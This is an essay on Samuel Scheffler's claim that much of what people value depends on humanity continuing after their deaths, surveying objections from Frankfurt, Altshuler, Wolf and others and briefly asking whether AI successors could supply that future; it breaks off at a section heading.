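# How much of human activity depends on humanity's future, and could AI heirs supply it?

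## What does the afterlife dependence thesis claim?

The afterlife dependence thesis is the claim in moral philosophy that much of what matters to people, or is valuable, depends on other people living on after them. "Afterlife" here means the continued existence of other people after one's own death, also called the collective afterlife, so someone who expects no personal survival can still be confident of it. Samuel Scheffler (2012), a moral and political philosopher at New York University, set out the thesis in *The Afterlife*, two Tanner Lectures he gave at Berkeley. Oxford University Press published the lectures in 2013 as *Death and the Afterlife*, with a third lecture on death and immortality, comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny, and Scheffler's replies.

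These ideas predate the lectures. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, discusses two forerunners. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1961 that secular people replace the hope of personal immortality with the hope that their works will outlast them. A nuclear war would take away this hope too, he argued, because it would destroy the works along with everyone who might remember their makers. The French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir held that a finished project is only a starting point that others may build on or ignore, so anyone who acts is already counting on other people to carry the action further. Scheffler contributed two thought experiments that let readers test for this dependence in themselves.

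### What valuing involves

Scheffler begins by distinguishing valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Many people believe that the cello repertoire is valuable, but far fewer value it. On his account, a person who values a thing believes that it is valuable, is open to a range of emotions about it, such as excitement when it goes well and distress when it is in danger, and feels that it merits those emotions. She also treats facts about it as reasons when she decides what to do.

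Valuing combines belief, emotion and readiness to act, so an activity can lose importance for a person in several ways. She may see weaker reasons to continue it, care less whether it succeeds, or come to doubt that it is worth doing at all. Scheffler includes all of these when he asks whether an activity would "matter less".

His "we" is deliberately loose. It covers him and anyone who shares his attitudes, and he is thinking mainly of people who do not expect to survive their own deaths. He makes no universal claim, so a single reader who would not mind the end of humanity does not refute him. He also leaves open how many people share his attitudes. He offers no surveys or experiments, and he concedes that guesses about such remote circumstances may be unreliable.

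### Two ways for humanity to end

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live a normal life span but know that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler does not say how you came to know this or whether anyone else knows it. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman adds the assumptions that the economy does not collapse and that people go on meeting their obligations. He sets aside hunger and violence, which would obviously be bad for you, to ask the less obvious question of whether the missing future would be bad for you without them.

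Scheffler thinks that few people would be indifferent to the news because they will be dead by then. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences. A person's distress at the news is one of her experiences, but she would not feel it unless the later event already mattered to her. He also thinks that few people would add up all the happiness and misery that the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to mind. From this he infers that people want something other than the best total outcome. Timmerman doubts that inference with some reason, since people may skip the sum because they already assume that the future would contain more good than bad. Scheffler mentions a reading of this sort in a footnote and finds it implausible, but declines to argue against it. The dependence thesis does not require the inference that Timmerman doubts.

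He does expect dismay, and a large part of it would be grief for particular people. Everyone you love who is still alive a month after your death would die suddenly, and most of them too soon. This would horrify you even if the rest of humanity survived. It is therefore hard to tell from the doomsday scenario alone whether the end of humanity as such matters to you.

Scheffler adds the infertility scenario to remove this difficulty. He takes it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), which opens in a world where nobody has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years. Humanity will die out, but nobody will die early. If the prospect still appals you, the reason cannot be the early death of anyone you love. Nor can you be mourning particular future people, because those who are never born have no identities. Nations and traditions would still end sooner, though, and Scheffler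 grants that people attached to them would feel that as a particular loss.

In James's novel, suicide increases and those who remain become bored and listless. The British government opens pornography shops to maintain some interest in sex in case the infertility is temporary. Scheffler claims no special authority for a novelist's guesses, except that James had thought seriously about the subject and wanted readers to find her world credible. But he finds it plausible that, much as in the novel, apathy and despair would be widespread, institutions would decay, and people would generally lose the conviction that much is worth doing.

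### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler's argument needs only the core of that picture, the afterlife conjecture. He predicts that people facing humanity's imminent end would lose confidence in the value of many activities, no longer see reason to pursue them and grow emotionally detached from them. He finds this plausible, hopes his audience will agree, and assumes it without proof to see what follows. He does not specify how many activities "many" covers. Altshuler observes that Scheffler and his critics often disagree mainly about how many projects would keep their value and how much of it they would keep.

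The conjecture is striking when compared with how people respond to ordinary death. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, and few people conclude that their work is pointless. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that no one is born after them. If that difference would make people's activities lose their importance, then in one respect the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

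Half of this comparison can be observed, since many people who do not believe in a personal afterlife pursue careers, friendships and causes as wholeheartedly as anyone else. Scheffler has to conjecture the other half, how people would live without a collective afterlife. He thinks the asymmetry surprises people because they take humanity's survival for granted and so never find out how much they rely on it. In his view, people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after their own deaths, but not forever. That is why it is comic when Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall*, gives up his homework because the universe will one day break apart.

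Strangers matter more only in a narrow sense. Scheffler's main point is that people's confidence in what they do depends more on humanity's survival than on their own. He treats whether they would also do more to secure humanity's survival as a separate question, and tests it with a choice between dying sooner while humanity lasts long after you and living longer as the only human being on earth. He would take the earlier death without hesitation, but he admits this is largely because a solitary life seems to him almost without value. His choice therefore reflects loneliness more than concern for posterity. Kolodny suggested a better version, in which the longer life comes with ordinary company and humanity perishes when you do. Anyone who still picks the earlier death must care about what happens after they die.

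In his Boston Review review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston reports that Wolf and Frankfurt both resisted the suggestion that the thesis shows people to be less selfish than they suppose. If the end of humanity would ruin my ability to care about my own life, then I have a self-regarding reason to hope that humanity survives. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little. He went further in a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), and called the self-interested interpretation a misreading. In her review of that book, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes his answer that people have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because those generations matter to them, and that future generations do not matter solely because people have this interest. She finds the reply obscure, but it does at least rule out the view that future generations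 matter only as a means of keeping living people happy.

Even if the conjecture is right that people would despair, its meaning depends on why they would. The despair might only be shock, since most people in the infertile world grew up expecting humanity to go on. A generation that had always known it would be the last might be as calm about that as people now are about their own mortality. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and thinks it at least as likely that such a generation would lack confidence in its activities from the start. Both views are guesses, because there is no actual last generation to observe.

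Self-interest is a more serious rival explanation. The youngest people in an infertile world will grow old with nobody to produce food or nurse them, and older generations could also suffer as each group became less willing to support its elders. Scheffler responds by supposing that caregiver robots and other suitable programs, set up in advance, keep the last people comfortable until they die. If self-interest were the whole explanation, those people could then contemplate the end of humanity as calmly as people now contemplate their own deaths, which he finds incredible. The robots in this reply only provide care, so it does not settle how people would feel about machines that took over the projects the last people leave behind.

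### Three dependence theses

A prediction about how people would feel does not settle whether they would be right. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three theses. (He calls them "dependency" theses.)

| Thesis | What is at stake | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudinal | Whether many things matter to us | Our confidence that other people will live on after us |
| Evaluative | Whether those things are valuable, whatever we feel about them | The actual existence of people after us |
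| Justificatory | Whether we have good reason to let those things matter to us | The actual existence of people after us |

He illustrates the difference with the example of a drug. Suppose humanity is about to die out, your work has therefore stopped mattering to you, and someone offers you a drug that will make you falsely believe humanity has a long future. After taking it, you would value your work again. But before taking it, you would not think the drug was about to make your work valuable. This suggests that you think the value of your work depends on the future itself, not on your beliefs about it, and so that you accept the evaluative thesis.

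Suppose an all-powerful being offers either to give you the drug or to restore humanity's future, along with a well-founded belief in it. Few people would think these were equally good ways to make their work matter to them again. The drug would make you devoted to your work without giving you a good reason to be. Anyone who agrees with this also accepts the justificatory thesis.

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about attitudes, so it directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. Its support for the evaluative and justificatory theses is indirect and limited. If people would lose heart as Scheffler expects, that is evidence that they tacitly believe these two theses, but tacit beliefs can be false. Scheffler acknowledges that everyone in the infertile world might lose confidence in activities that were in fact as valuable as ever.

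Scheffler thinks such a mistake is unlikely for a cancer researcher, or for someone whose aim is the survival of a particular community. He is unsure about intellectual work. Suppose a historian loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, or a political philosopher no longer sees the value of writing another article on John Rawls. They may be wrong, or they may have discovered that the value of such work had always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler finds the second description tempting but does not insist on it.

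Johnston, Boston Review's reviewer, thinks Scheffler himself holds the justificatory thesis. He takes the drug example as strong evidence of this, because Scheffler treats the despair throughout the lectures as a reasonable response and not merely a typical one. Scheffler's later wording also supports this reading. Greaves quotes him as writing in 2018 that the value of many of our activities depends on humanity's survival, which is a claim about value rather than attitudes. She accepts the claim for the sake of argument, but adds that people do not obviously lead more valuable lives if future generations exist.

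"Depends" also has to mean more than "could not happen without". Nothing would matter to anyone without oxygen, and a missing mineral in the diet might make people lose interest in their pursuits, but nobody concludes that the mineral matters more to them than their own lives. Scheffler raises this difficulty himself. He answers that the collective afterlife, unlike the mineral, matters to people in its own right, and that they would see its loss as a reason to care less about other things, whereas a mineral deficiency would only cause them to care less. Johnston objects further that everything people care about depends on the Big Bang, which nobody cherishes for that reason. Scheffler's answer seems good enough for the dependence thesis, which needs only the distinction between reasons and causes. The comparison between strangers and loved ones is harder to defend, because it requires weighing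 how much strangers matter in their own right, which the scenarios do not measure.

In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher merges the three theses into one and calls the collective afterlife an "important" condition of a valuable life. He chose that adjective because he doubts that Scheffler means a necessary or sufficient condition. This reading fits the word "many" in the conjecture. Scheffler sometimes writes as if humanity's history were the frame for all valuing, but the activities he lists support a more modest claim.

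### Which activities are vulnerable

A scientist looking for a cure for cancer, for example, is pursuing a long-term project, an activity whose success or benefits lie largely after the death of the person who pursues it. An early end to humanity would damage her project in two ways. First, today's best research may be only one of many steps toward a cure, in which case the cure would probably never be found. Second, even if she found the cure tomorrow, it could help people only for the short time remaining, whereas the point of her work is to prevent suffering and death among large numbers of people over many years.

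Either weakness alone is enough to make an activity depend on humanity's future. An engineer who strengthens a bridge against earthquakes may finish the job next year, but the work is worth doing only if people go on crossing the bridge for decades. Scheffler finds one or both weaknesses in much scientific, technological and medical research, and in political activism, institutional reform, construction and environmental protection.

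A critic could object that this is only common sense, since it is irrational to work towards a goal that nobody can reach. Scheffler agrees that the scientist would stop, but he finds it notable that she was willing to start, because it shows that people happily pursue goals they do not expect anyone to reach in their own lifetimes. This reply is fair, but it leaves the claim that projects like hers depend on a future close to a truism. To tell people something new about themselves, the thesis has to hold for activities without a distant goal.

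Work for an audience may depend on humanity's future. Novelists, composers and scholars mostly aren't pursuing a practical goal such as a cure, but they write for readers or listeners, many of whom they imagine living in the future. Under the doomsday scenario, some audience would remain for a while, and Scheffler at first says only that it is not obvious whether artists and historians would carry on as before. After introducing the infertile world, he counts creative projects among the threatened activities.

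Traditions are vulnerable to humanity's end because, as Scheffler defines them, their organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life span of any single person or generation. Participants act as custodians, and if humanity ended, nobody would be left to receive what they had looked after. Altshuler applies the idea to hobbies. Someone may take up brewing beer just for the pleasure of experimenting, but people who stay with a craft for a long time tend to want others to practise it after them. On this view, the thought of humanity's end would trouble a devoted brewer more than a beginner.

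Group causes fail in a similar way. Many people work for the survival or flourishing of a nation, a people or a local community, and no such group outlives humanity. Belonging to a group also lets a person picture the world after her death as one in which she would still be at home. Scheffler calls this a personalised relation to the future, and he compares the future seen this way to a party that one had to leave early. Family ties and friendships provide this relation too. Under the doomsday scenario, Scheffler expects people to lose much of their motivation to have children, and with it the many activities involved in raising them.

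Scheffler is much less certain about ordinary enjoyments. James's narrator still turns to books, music, food, wine and nature, but seldom enjoys them. Scheffler thinks the end of humanity might reduce people's capacity for enjoyment quite generally, even of a novel or an excellent meal. He expects individuals to differ more on this than on anything else in the list, though, and he says the conjecture doesn't depend on settling it. *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short version of the argument published in the *New York Times* in 2013, is milder still. There, people in the infertile world still enjoy music, food and time with family, although their enjoyment may be less fulfilling and have some sadness in it.

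### What would keep its importance

Some things would matter as much in the infertile world as they did before. A person in severe pain would still want it to end, and the disappearance of future generations would not make relief any less important to her. Scheffler takes this as a sign of how much relief from pain matters, or of the particular way it matters. Caring for a patient who is suffering today would therefore remain as important as before, even though searching for a distant cure might matter less.

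Friendship and other close relationships would also keep a good deal of their importance. They might even become more important, because people would look to each other for solidarity and comfort as the end approached. But Scheffler notes that friends normally bring their other interests to the friendship, and it is hard to predict what would become of it if both had lost confidence in those interests. He is also unsure how people would regard their friends if they had lost their idea of what a good life as a whole looks like.

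The collective afterlife itself logically has to be an exception to the thesis. One premise of the argument is that people in the infertile world would be appalled by the missing future. The future would therefore still matter to them, even though they have no confidence in it and it will not come. If it mattered only when it was going to exist, nobody would mind its absence.

Games, like pain relief, do not depend on humanity's future for their importance, but in their case this is because so little is at stake. A Monopoly player may care a great deal about putting a hotel on her square while knowing that it matters to nothing outside the game. News of humanity's end would not change that. It might still change whether people want to play. Scheffler suggests that part of the pleasure of a game is relief from things that really matter, and this relief might lose its appeal once few things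 did. On the other hand, people with little of real importance left to them might settle for the pretend importance of games.

In Scheffler's two scenarios, nothing replaces humanity, although a footnote in his lectures allows that nonhuman persons might be some consolation. Timmerman stipulates that no sentient life will follow the last human being. Suppose instead that AI systems ("AI heirs") carried on some of humanity's activities after it had ended. How much of what people now value needs a future at all, and how much of that could AI heirs provide?

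## Do activities valued for their own sake need a future?

Harry Frankfurt, a Princeton philosopher best known for his work on free will and on what it means to care about something, thought that much less depends on humanity's future than Scheffler supposes. In "How the Afterlife Matters", his comment on Scheffler's lectures, he argues that anything people value for its own sake would still matter to them even if they knew that doomsday was coming. He writes that an artist may find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting, although nobody will be around to admire it once the earth is gone, and he says the same of a string quartet and a novel. Oxford University Press's study questions on the essay also list music and friendship among the things he thinks people value partly for their own sake.

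Scheffler named comfort and pleasure as the goods least likely to suffer under doomsday. Frankfurt's objection extends this exemption to everything that people value for its own sake, by which he means anything whose value to them does not depend "entirely" on the importance of something else (quoted in Altshuler, *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*). The word "entirely" lets in things that people value only partly for their own sake, so the exemption doesn't show that everything it covers would keep its full importance. Suppose a composer cares about her quartet partly for its own sake and partly because she hopes that musicians will play it in a hundred years. Frankfurt's exemption covers the quartet, yet doomsday would still take away part of what she cared about. Frankfurt can conclude that the quartet would keep some of its importance, but Scheffler can agree, since he is also talking about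 activities that would merely come to matter less.

The exemption may even cover the scientist looking for a cure for cancer, Scheffler's clearest example of someone who needs a future. Timmerman says that doomsday would significantly undermine the value of projects like hers, but not that it would destroy that value. He cites Frankfurt for the possibility that such research is valuable in itself, because it is difficult and takes an ingenuity that people acquire only through years of specialised work. Probably little of the value of her project would survive, because a scientist who wanted only a difficult problem could find one elsewhere, and most people who choose this one want the cure.

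According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt suggests that people's desire for humanity to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. Scheffler answers a similar suggestion about the wish to have descendants in his lectures. He says that evolution may explain why parents love their children, but that doesn't show their love is unreal. He is right that a desire can be genuine whatever produced it. But a person can want two things without either desire depending on the other. The composer may want humanity to survive and also want to finish her quartet, and her grief about humanity need not make the quartet any less worth finishing.

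### Believing in an activity and being moved to do it

Altshuler sides with Scheffler. He thinks Frankfurt overlooks the difference between valuing a thing and valuing the work of producing it. Altshuler says that if doomsday were coming, he might still believe philosophy is valuable in itself but see no point in producing more of it, however satisfying he found the work.

Altshuler illustrates this by imagining Frankfurt stranded on a desert island with a quill and a scroll. Frankfurt knows for certain that the sea will swallow the island shortly after he dies, before anyone could discover it. Altshuler suspects that most people in this position would not pass the time by writing a reply to Scheffler, though they might be reluctant to admit it. They could find Scheffler's thesis interesting in itself, know that they cannot think it through properly without writing, and still not write. He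 calls this a strange but not uncommon kind of motivational paralysis.

Altshuler thinks it is too romantic to suppose that most artists and philosophers work only because they find the work satisfying. Even a Jackson Pollock painting, which may look effortless, almost certainly took hard work, and doomsday threatens the motivation for hard work. An artist could badly want to express herself and still be unable to make herself do the work. Altshuler allows that a few people might be driven enough to carry on.

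This is believable as psychology. For Scheffler, valuing includes readiness to act, so a philosopher who can no longer bring himself to write has at least partly stopped valuing philosophy. The example therefore supports the attitudinal thesis, which is about what matters to people, but not the evaluative thesis, because the philosopher still believes philosophy is valuable and Altshuler gives no reason to think him wrong. Frankfurt could accept everything Altshuler says about motivation and still maintain that the reply to Scheffler would be worth writing.

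Altshuler also argues that people find creative work satisfying because they want to produce something for an audience, and that the activity itself changes without one. Philosophers, for example, do not send their papers to other philosophers only to get them published. However sure they are that a paper is good, he says, its quality becomes manifest only when other people appreciate it. He cites Aristotle's remark that people who seek honour want it from competent judges and for the right reasons, and adds that they still want the honour. He concludes that an achievement is in an important sense incomplete without an audience. The audience may be imagined, but artists will find it harder to work for one they know will never exist.

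However, an artist facing doomsday keeps her living admirers and loses only the later ones, whereas Frankfurt on his island has no admirers. Altshuler concedes that Frankfurt can therefore accept the example and say that it shows only how much people's projects depend on their contemporaries.

To test whether these activities need a future, the example would have to remove posterity without also removing company. The island could instead have thirty castaways, several of them philosophers, with the sea destroying nothing until the last of them has died. They would probably sing, tell stories and argue, and one of them might well write a reply to Scheffler for the others to attack. People already put a lot of effort into things that only those present will ever hear, such as an improvised solo or a wedding speech. Wedding guests do take humanity's future for granted, so the comparison is imperfect,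 but it shows that people can care about making something without expecting a later audience for it.

Altshuler suggests two reasons why the audience might still have to extend into the future. One is that approval has to be ongoing, because otherwise good work would look no different from work that happens to suit a fashion. Later judges may well be better at telling these apart, but the artist will be dead by then, so she has to rely on her own judgement and that of her contemporaries either way. Altshuler could reply that later approval helps to make the work good, since he thinks that receiving honour is part of what makes someone worthy of it. But then a painting's quality would remain unsettled for as long as people kept looking at it, which is a lot to accept in order to answer Frankfurt.

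His other reason, which he takes from Scheffler, is that creative work gets part of its value from contributing to an ongoing conversation. This is more convincing for scholarship than for painting a still life. But even scholars respond to earlier work as well as inviting later work. A philosopher who solves a problem that Scheffler raised has solved it whether or not anyone replies. Doomsday would still prevent her from giving later philosophers something to work on, which may be the main reason some philosophers do philosophy.

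In a footnote, Altshuler reverses Frankfurt's ranking of what would survive doomsday. He points out that if universities kept hiring and promoting people as usual, fashionable work would help an academic's career as much under doomsday as it does now. People would still need a comfortable life, even if the work that paid for it seemed otherwise pointless. He concludes that doomsday would damage people's engagement with intrinsic value far more than their engagement with instrumental value. But a salary is useful only because of what people can do with it. If it were still useful in humanity's last decades, some of the things it paid for, such as good food or freedom from pain, would still have to be worth having for their own sake. This supports Frankfurt, at least about comfort and pleasure.

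### What "for its own sake" leaves open

Even if people value something for its own sake, Frankfurt still cannot conclude directly that it needs no future. In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, explained why such an inference fails. Philosophers often contrast intrinsic value with instrumental value, as though everything good were either good in itself or good as a means. Korsgaard argues that this contrast confuses two questions: whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether its goodness lies in the thing itself or comes from something else.

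A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Its value is conditional if it depends on something else being true. Korsgaard distinguishes these two ideas, which allows a thing to have final value that is also conditional. Kant thought happiness had this kind of value. People want happiness for its own sake, but in his view it is good only if the person who has it also has a good will. Korsgaard also gives the example of a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Its owner may prize it for its own sake, as she would an ornament, but she would probably not prize it in the same way if nobody could cook with it.

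Frankfurt's argument therefore has a missing premise. He starts from the fact that artists value their work for its own sake and concludes that it would keep its value in the doomsday scenario. This follows only if the value of such work does not depend on humanity having a future. That is not true of everything people value for its own sake. A gardener may love laying out an avenue of oaks for its own sake, with no thought of payment or praise, and still think it absurd to plant one if nobody will ever walk under the grown trees.

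The premise is more plausible for paintings and friendships. A painting is presumably marvellous because of its colour, its composition and what it lets a viewer see. A friendship is good because of how the friends treat each other and what they enjoy together. News of doomsday changes none of this. Frankfurt's case is better if he relies on these features rather than on the artist's satisfaction. An artist is satisfied because she thinks she has made something good. If its goodness did depend on the future, her satisfaction would rest on a mistake, like the renewed devotion of someone who has taken Scheffler's drug.

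Korsgaard's distinction does not show that Scheffler is right either. It shows only that the value of a painting could be conditional on a human future. That value could also be conditional on many other things, such as the painter's talent or somebody alive looking at the picture. Scheffler has to explain why the existence of people a century from now is one of the conditions. He can do this easily for cancer research, where those people are the patients, but he needs a different kind of argument for the painting.

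### Activities with and without an end point

Perhaps the prospect of doomsday doesn't undermine an activity that has no end point to reach. In *Midlife* (2017), Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses two terms from linguistics to distinguish such activities from others. A telic activity aims at a final state that completes it, as walking home aims at being home. An atelic activity, such as going for a stroll, has no such aim, so you can stop at any time but never complete it. Listening to music and spending time with friends are also atelic. Aristotle noticed the same difference when he observed that someone looking at a thing has already seen it, while someone building a house has not yet built it.

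Setiya uses the distinction to explain why people can succeed at one project after another and still find their lives empty in middle age. Completing a project removes it from their lives, while an atelic activity is complete at every moment and cannot be used up. This also seems to protect atelic activities from doomsday. If the asteroid arrived halfway through a walk home, the walker would not get home, but someone out for a stroll would still have had a stroll, though a shorter one.

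But long-term projects and telic activities are not the same thing. Painting a picture is telic because the painter aims at a finished picture, but she may finish in a month, with decades to spare. Looking after a tradition is atelic because the task is never complete, but it would lose much of its point if no one would inherit the tradition. Scheffler found two weaknesses in cancer research, and Setiya's distinction bears only on one of them, the danger of not finishing. It does not show who has to exist for an activity to be worth doing.

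A better way to tell which activities need a future is to ask how much of what makes an activity good comes after the death of the person doing it. Timmerman similarly divides projects by whether they aim to affect people who already exist or to benefit people who do not exist yet, though he notes that a single project can have both aims. He thinks that more often than not people choose careers, hobbies and goals with existing people in mind, although he gives no figures.

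### A mathematician in the infertile world

Suppose a fifty-year-old mathematician learns that no more children will be born. She loves thinking about prime numbers, hopes to prove a particular conjecture about them, and wants to advance her field. Before the news, she never had to ask how much each of these mattered to her, because the same work served all three.

Her enjoyment of thinking about primes is atelic and needs nothing from the future. An afternoon when a pattern becomes clear to her is as absorbing as it was before the news, if she can still concentrate. Proving the conjecture is telic, but she may manage it within her lifetime. She would then understand why it is true, have done something very difficult, and be able to explain the proof to her colleagues. The youngest people alive could study with her for years, so even her teaching would stop only gradually.

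She can still advance the field in the sense of helping people know more about prime numbers, though that knowledge would last only as long as the people who had it. But she can no longer hope that later mathematicians will use her theorem to prove things she never thought of. This would change which problems were worth choosing. Mathematicians sometimes spend years developing general methods that are valuable only when other people apply them. In the infertile world, she would have good reason to drop such work and choose problems she could finish and enjoy.

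This sorting assumes that she can lose one source of value without affecting the others, and for some people that would be false. Perhaps she enjoys thinking about primes only because she believes that she is contributing to something. Mathematicians sometimes learn that a rival has already published the result they were working on, so finishing their own proof would no longer be a contribution. If she would still want to work out the proof in that situation, her enjoyment does not depend on contributing, but if she would lose all interest in the problem, it probably does. This test is only approximate, because she could still hope to contribute something later.

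Understanding prime numbers would still matter to the mathematician in the infertile world, and not because the rules of a game made it matter, as in Scheffler's Monopoly. What she found out about them would be true whether or not anyone was doing mathematics. If understanding something difficult is good in itself, she would still get that good. Losing her successors would be a real loss, but how large a loss depends on how much she was working for them. Another mathematician who did the same work but cared mainly about founding a school would lose much more.

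### Human history as the frame

Scheffler's more ambitious reply to Frankfurt would make this kind of sorting impossible. He points out that people ordinarily count the enjoyment of art, knowledge and food as part of a good life, and so have a view about the place of these goods in "a human life as a whole". But people may be able to think of a life as a whole only because they see it as one link in a chain of lives and generations. If so, nobody can assume that reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, trying to understand quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal would offer the same rewards if the chain were about to end. He adds that people could not even be confident that anything in such a world would count as a good life.

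Scheffler puts this cautiously in his first lecture, with a "perhaps". In the second he says more boldly that humanity, as an ongoing historical project, is the implicit frame of reference for most judgements about what matters. He means this to include people with solitary interests, since even a hermit who has no wish to contribute to society formed his values in a world where everyone assumed that human life was a thriving enterprise. He even believes that people need humanity to have a future for the idea of things mattering to remain secure. On this view, the mathematician cannot set aside her hopes for the field and keep her enjoyment of thinking, because the worth of that enjoyment depended on the same frame of reference.

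Timmerman tests the claim with the case of Alice, an artist commissioned to carve a grand ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving it, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and appreciate it exactly as much as she expected. If the frame matters as Scheffler suggests, the sculpture should now be worth less, for instance because the tradition of sculpting will die out. Timmerman thinks Alice would be misguided to conclude that it is worth less.

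Timmerman's ice sculpture is a better example here than Frankfurt's painting, because infertility takes away none of the sculpture's viewers, whereas doomsday takes away some of the painting's. Infertility changes only what happens to humanity long after the ice has melted. Timmerman admits that reasonable people disagree about the intuition he relies on, and he still thinks Scheffler's view could be right. But anyone who shares the intuition has an example of a work of art whose value does not depend on humanity having a future.

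The holistic reply defeats the separation only if the goods in a life get their value so completely from the whole life that none would keep it on its own. Scheffler's own exceptions make this hard to maintain. He accepts that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in the infertile world, so at least one good does not depend on humanity having a future. If an hour of agony is bad whether or not humanity has a future, he needs to explain why an hour of delight would not be good. He might say that worries about the future spoil delight more easily than they dull pain. That may well be true, but then people in the infertile world would have less delight, and whatever delight they did have could be as valuable as before.

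The frame would also have to include the future as well as the past. The last generation would inherit languages, songs and theorems from earlier generations, and would itself live through the final part of human history. A person can see her life as a whole, and as part of something much larger, by looking back. Scheffler speaks of an "ongoing" history, but he doesn't show why a life must come in the middle of that history to have a place in it.

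One reason he might give comes from his account of valuing. To value something, he says, is normally to see reasons to preserve it, and lasting values give people stability as their desires change. Someone with no lasting values would resemble what Frankfurt calls a "wanton", a creature that acts on its desires without asking whether they are worth acting on. This ties valuing to time, but mostly to time within a person's own life. The mathematician can stay committed to her problem for thirty years, and organise her life around it, even if nobody will take it over when she dies.

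Scheffler would also need to show that the frame is a condition of value and not merely something people are used to. Altshuler, although he supports Scheffler's conjecture, describes people's projects as adaptations to mortality. People can finish very little in one lifetime, so they take up things that others will continue. These projects might well lose their point if people became immortal, but he says it would not follow that immortal beings could have no projects, only that they might have ones mortals could not understand. The same reasoning applies to a last generation. Projects that people chose on the assumption that others would follow them may fail when nobody does, but people who never made that assumption might choose different projects that were worth pursuing. Scheffler says that nobody can assume they know what a good life would consist of in such a world, and if so, nobody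 can assume that it would contain no good lives.

Finally, the frame would have to be compatible with the fact that humanity will end at some point. In his essay for IEET, Danaher describes Mark Johnston's objection that if Scheffler is right, life is a Ponzi scheme, because each generation's lives have meaning only if an endless line of generations follows. Scheffler can answer that a long future is enough, though he says he is not sure people have a reason for drawing the line there. He guesses that they do not know how to think about a span like billions of years. That would explain why humanity's distant end leaves people calm. It would not explain why a nearer end would destroy the value of their activities when a distant one does not, because a limit on what people can imagine is a fact about people and not about what their activities are worth.

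A more modest version of the holistic reply avoids most of these difficulties. Scheffler could say that without a human future, people would get somewhat less from everything, including a meal, a novel or an afternoon of mathematics. This seems quite likely, and if so, Frankfurt was wrong to expect such things to be unaffected. But some activities would lose more than others. The mathematician could find her afternoons of thinking sadder but still worth having, while her work on methods for future mathematicians had lost its purpose altogether.

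## If people lost heart, would they be making a mistake?

Even if the afterlife conjecture is true and people would lose heart, they might be wrong to do so. A person with severe depression may feel that nothing is worth doing, but her friends do not take that feeling as evidence that her work is worthless.

Losing heart could change a person's beliefs, her feelings, or both. A violinist in the infertile world might come to believe, perhaps falsely, that music is no longer worth playing. Or she might still think it worth playing but feel nothing when she plays. In that case she has lost something but made no mistake about music. Scheffler applies a similar standard when he defends the common wish to be remembered after death. He says that if people who have this wish make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief, it is hard to see on what basis anyone could criticise them. By the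 same standard, a last generation would not be irrational if it were merely sad, but it would be if it neglected its patients because it thought their comfort no longer mattered.

Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, says in a 2014 review of Scheffler's book for Metapsychology that he trusts nobody's intuitions about a world without a human future, including his own, because nobody has lived in one. He also complains that Scheffler often defends his bleak picture only by pointing out that nobody can be certain of the opposite. This is a fair criticism of Scheffler's prediction about how people would feel, but it matters less to whether despair would be justified, because people can examine what makes an activity good without guessing what mood they would be in.

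### Wolf's argument

Susan Wolf, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill known for her work on meaning in life, takes up this question in "The Significance of Doomsday", her comment on Scheffler's lectures. She agrees with much of what he says. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a blogger's summary of the essay, she thinks that confidence in humanity's survival matters enormously to how people understand the value of their activities. She thinks even people who live for pleasure might lose interest in it, though perhaps because their pleasures depend so much on other people. She is cautious about predicting reactions and admits that she cannot fully separate how people would react from how they should.

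Wolf accepts that the news would give people good reason to reconsider their goals, since some would be out of reach. She disagrees with Scheffler about how much would be left afterward. Many artists and scholars hope only to make a small contribution to their own generation, and she thinks they might give up but probably wouldn't. Someone writing the history of her town for the people who live there, for example, would still have her readers.

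She then argues that caring for and comforting other people would still be meaningful. The last generation would include many people who were ill, frightened or lonely. Scheffler already accepts that relieving severe pain would matter as much as ever, and this may commit him to more than he says. If it matters to comfort a dying man, it also matters to sing him a song that comforts him, and to practise the song beforehand. Cooking, repairing roofs and telling jokes could still matter for the same reason.

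This does not help a physicist whose research comforts nobody. To cover her case, Wolf must also claim that beauty and wisdom would still be worth pursuing for their own sake. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Wolf as saying that people should still find the time and motivation to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". The claims about beauty and wisdom rely on much the same thought as Frankfurt's objection and have the same gap, because something can be worth pursuing for its own sake but only under certain conditions. The claim about helping does not have this gap, since the people who need help would still be there.

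Wolf also grants that the news would disorient and unsettle people at first, but she sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". This sounds too brisk, because infertility would renew the loss each time something closed, first maternity wards, then primary schools, then universities. Scheffler would also deny that the despair was only shock. But neither point shows that people would be right to despair. Wolf need only claim that nothing people learned after the first shock would justify continuing to despair, and that could be true even if few of them managed to stop.

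She does not expect them to be happy. According to the blog's summary, she agrees with Scheffler about that and disagrees only about whether their lives could be meaningful. She can consistently hold both views. Hospice nurses, for example, are often sad at work, but their sadness gives them no reason to doubt that the work is worth doing.

### The Alvy Singer problem

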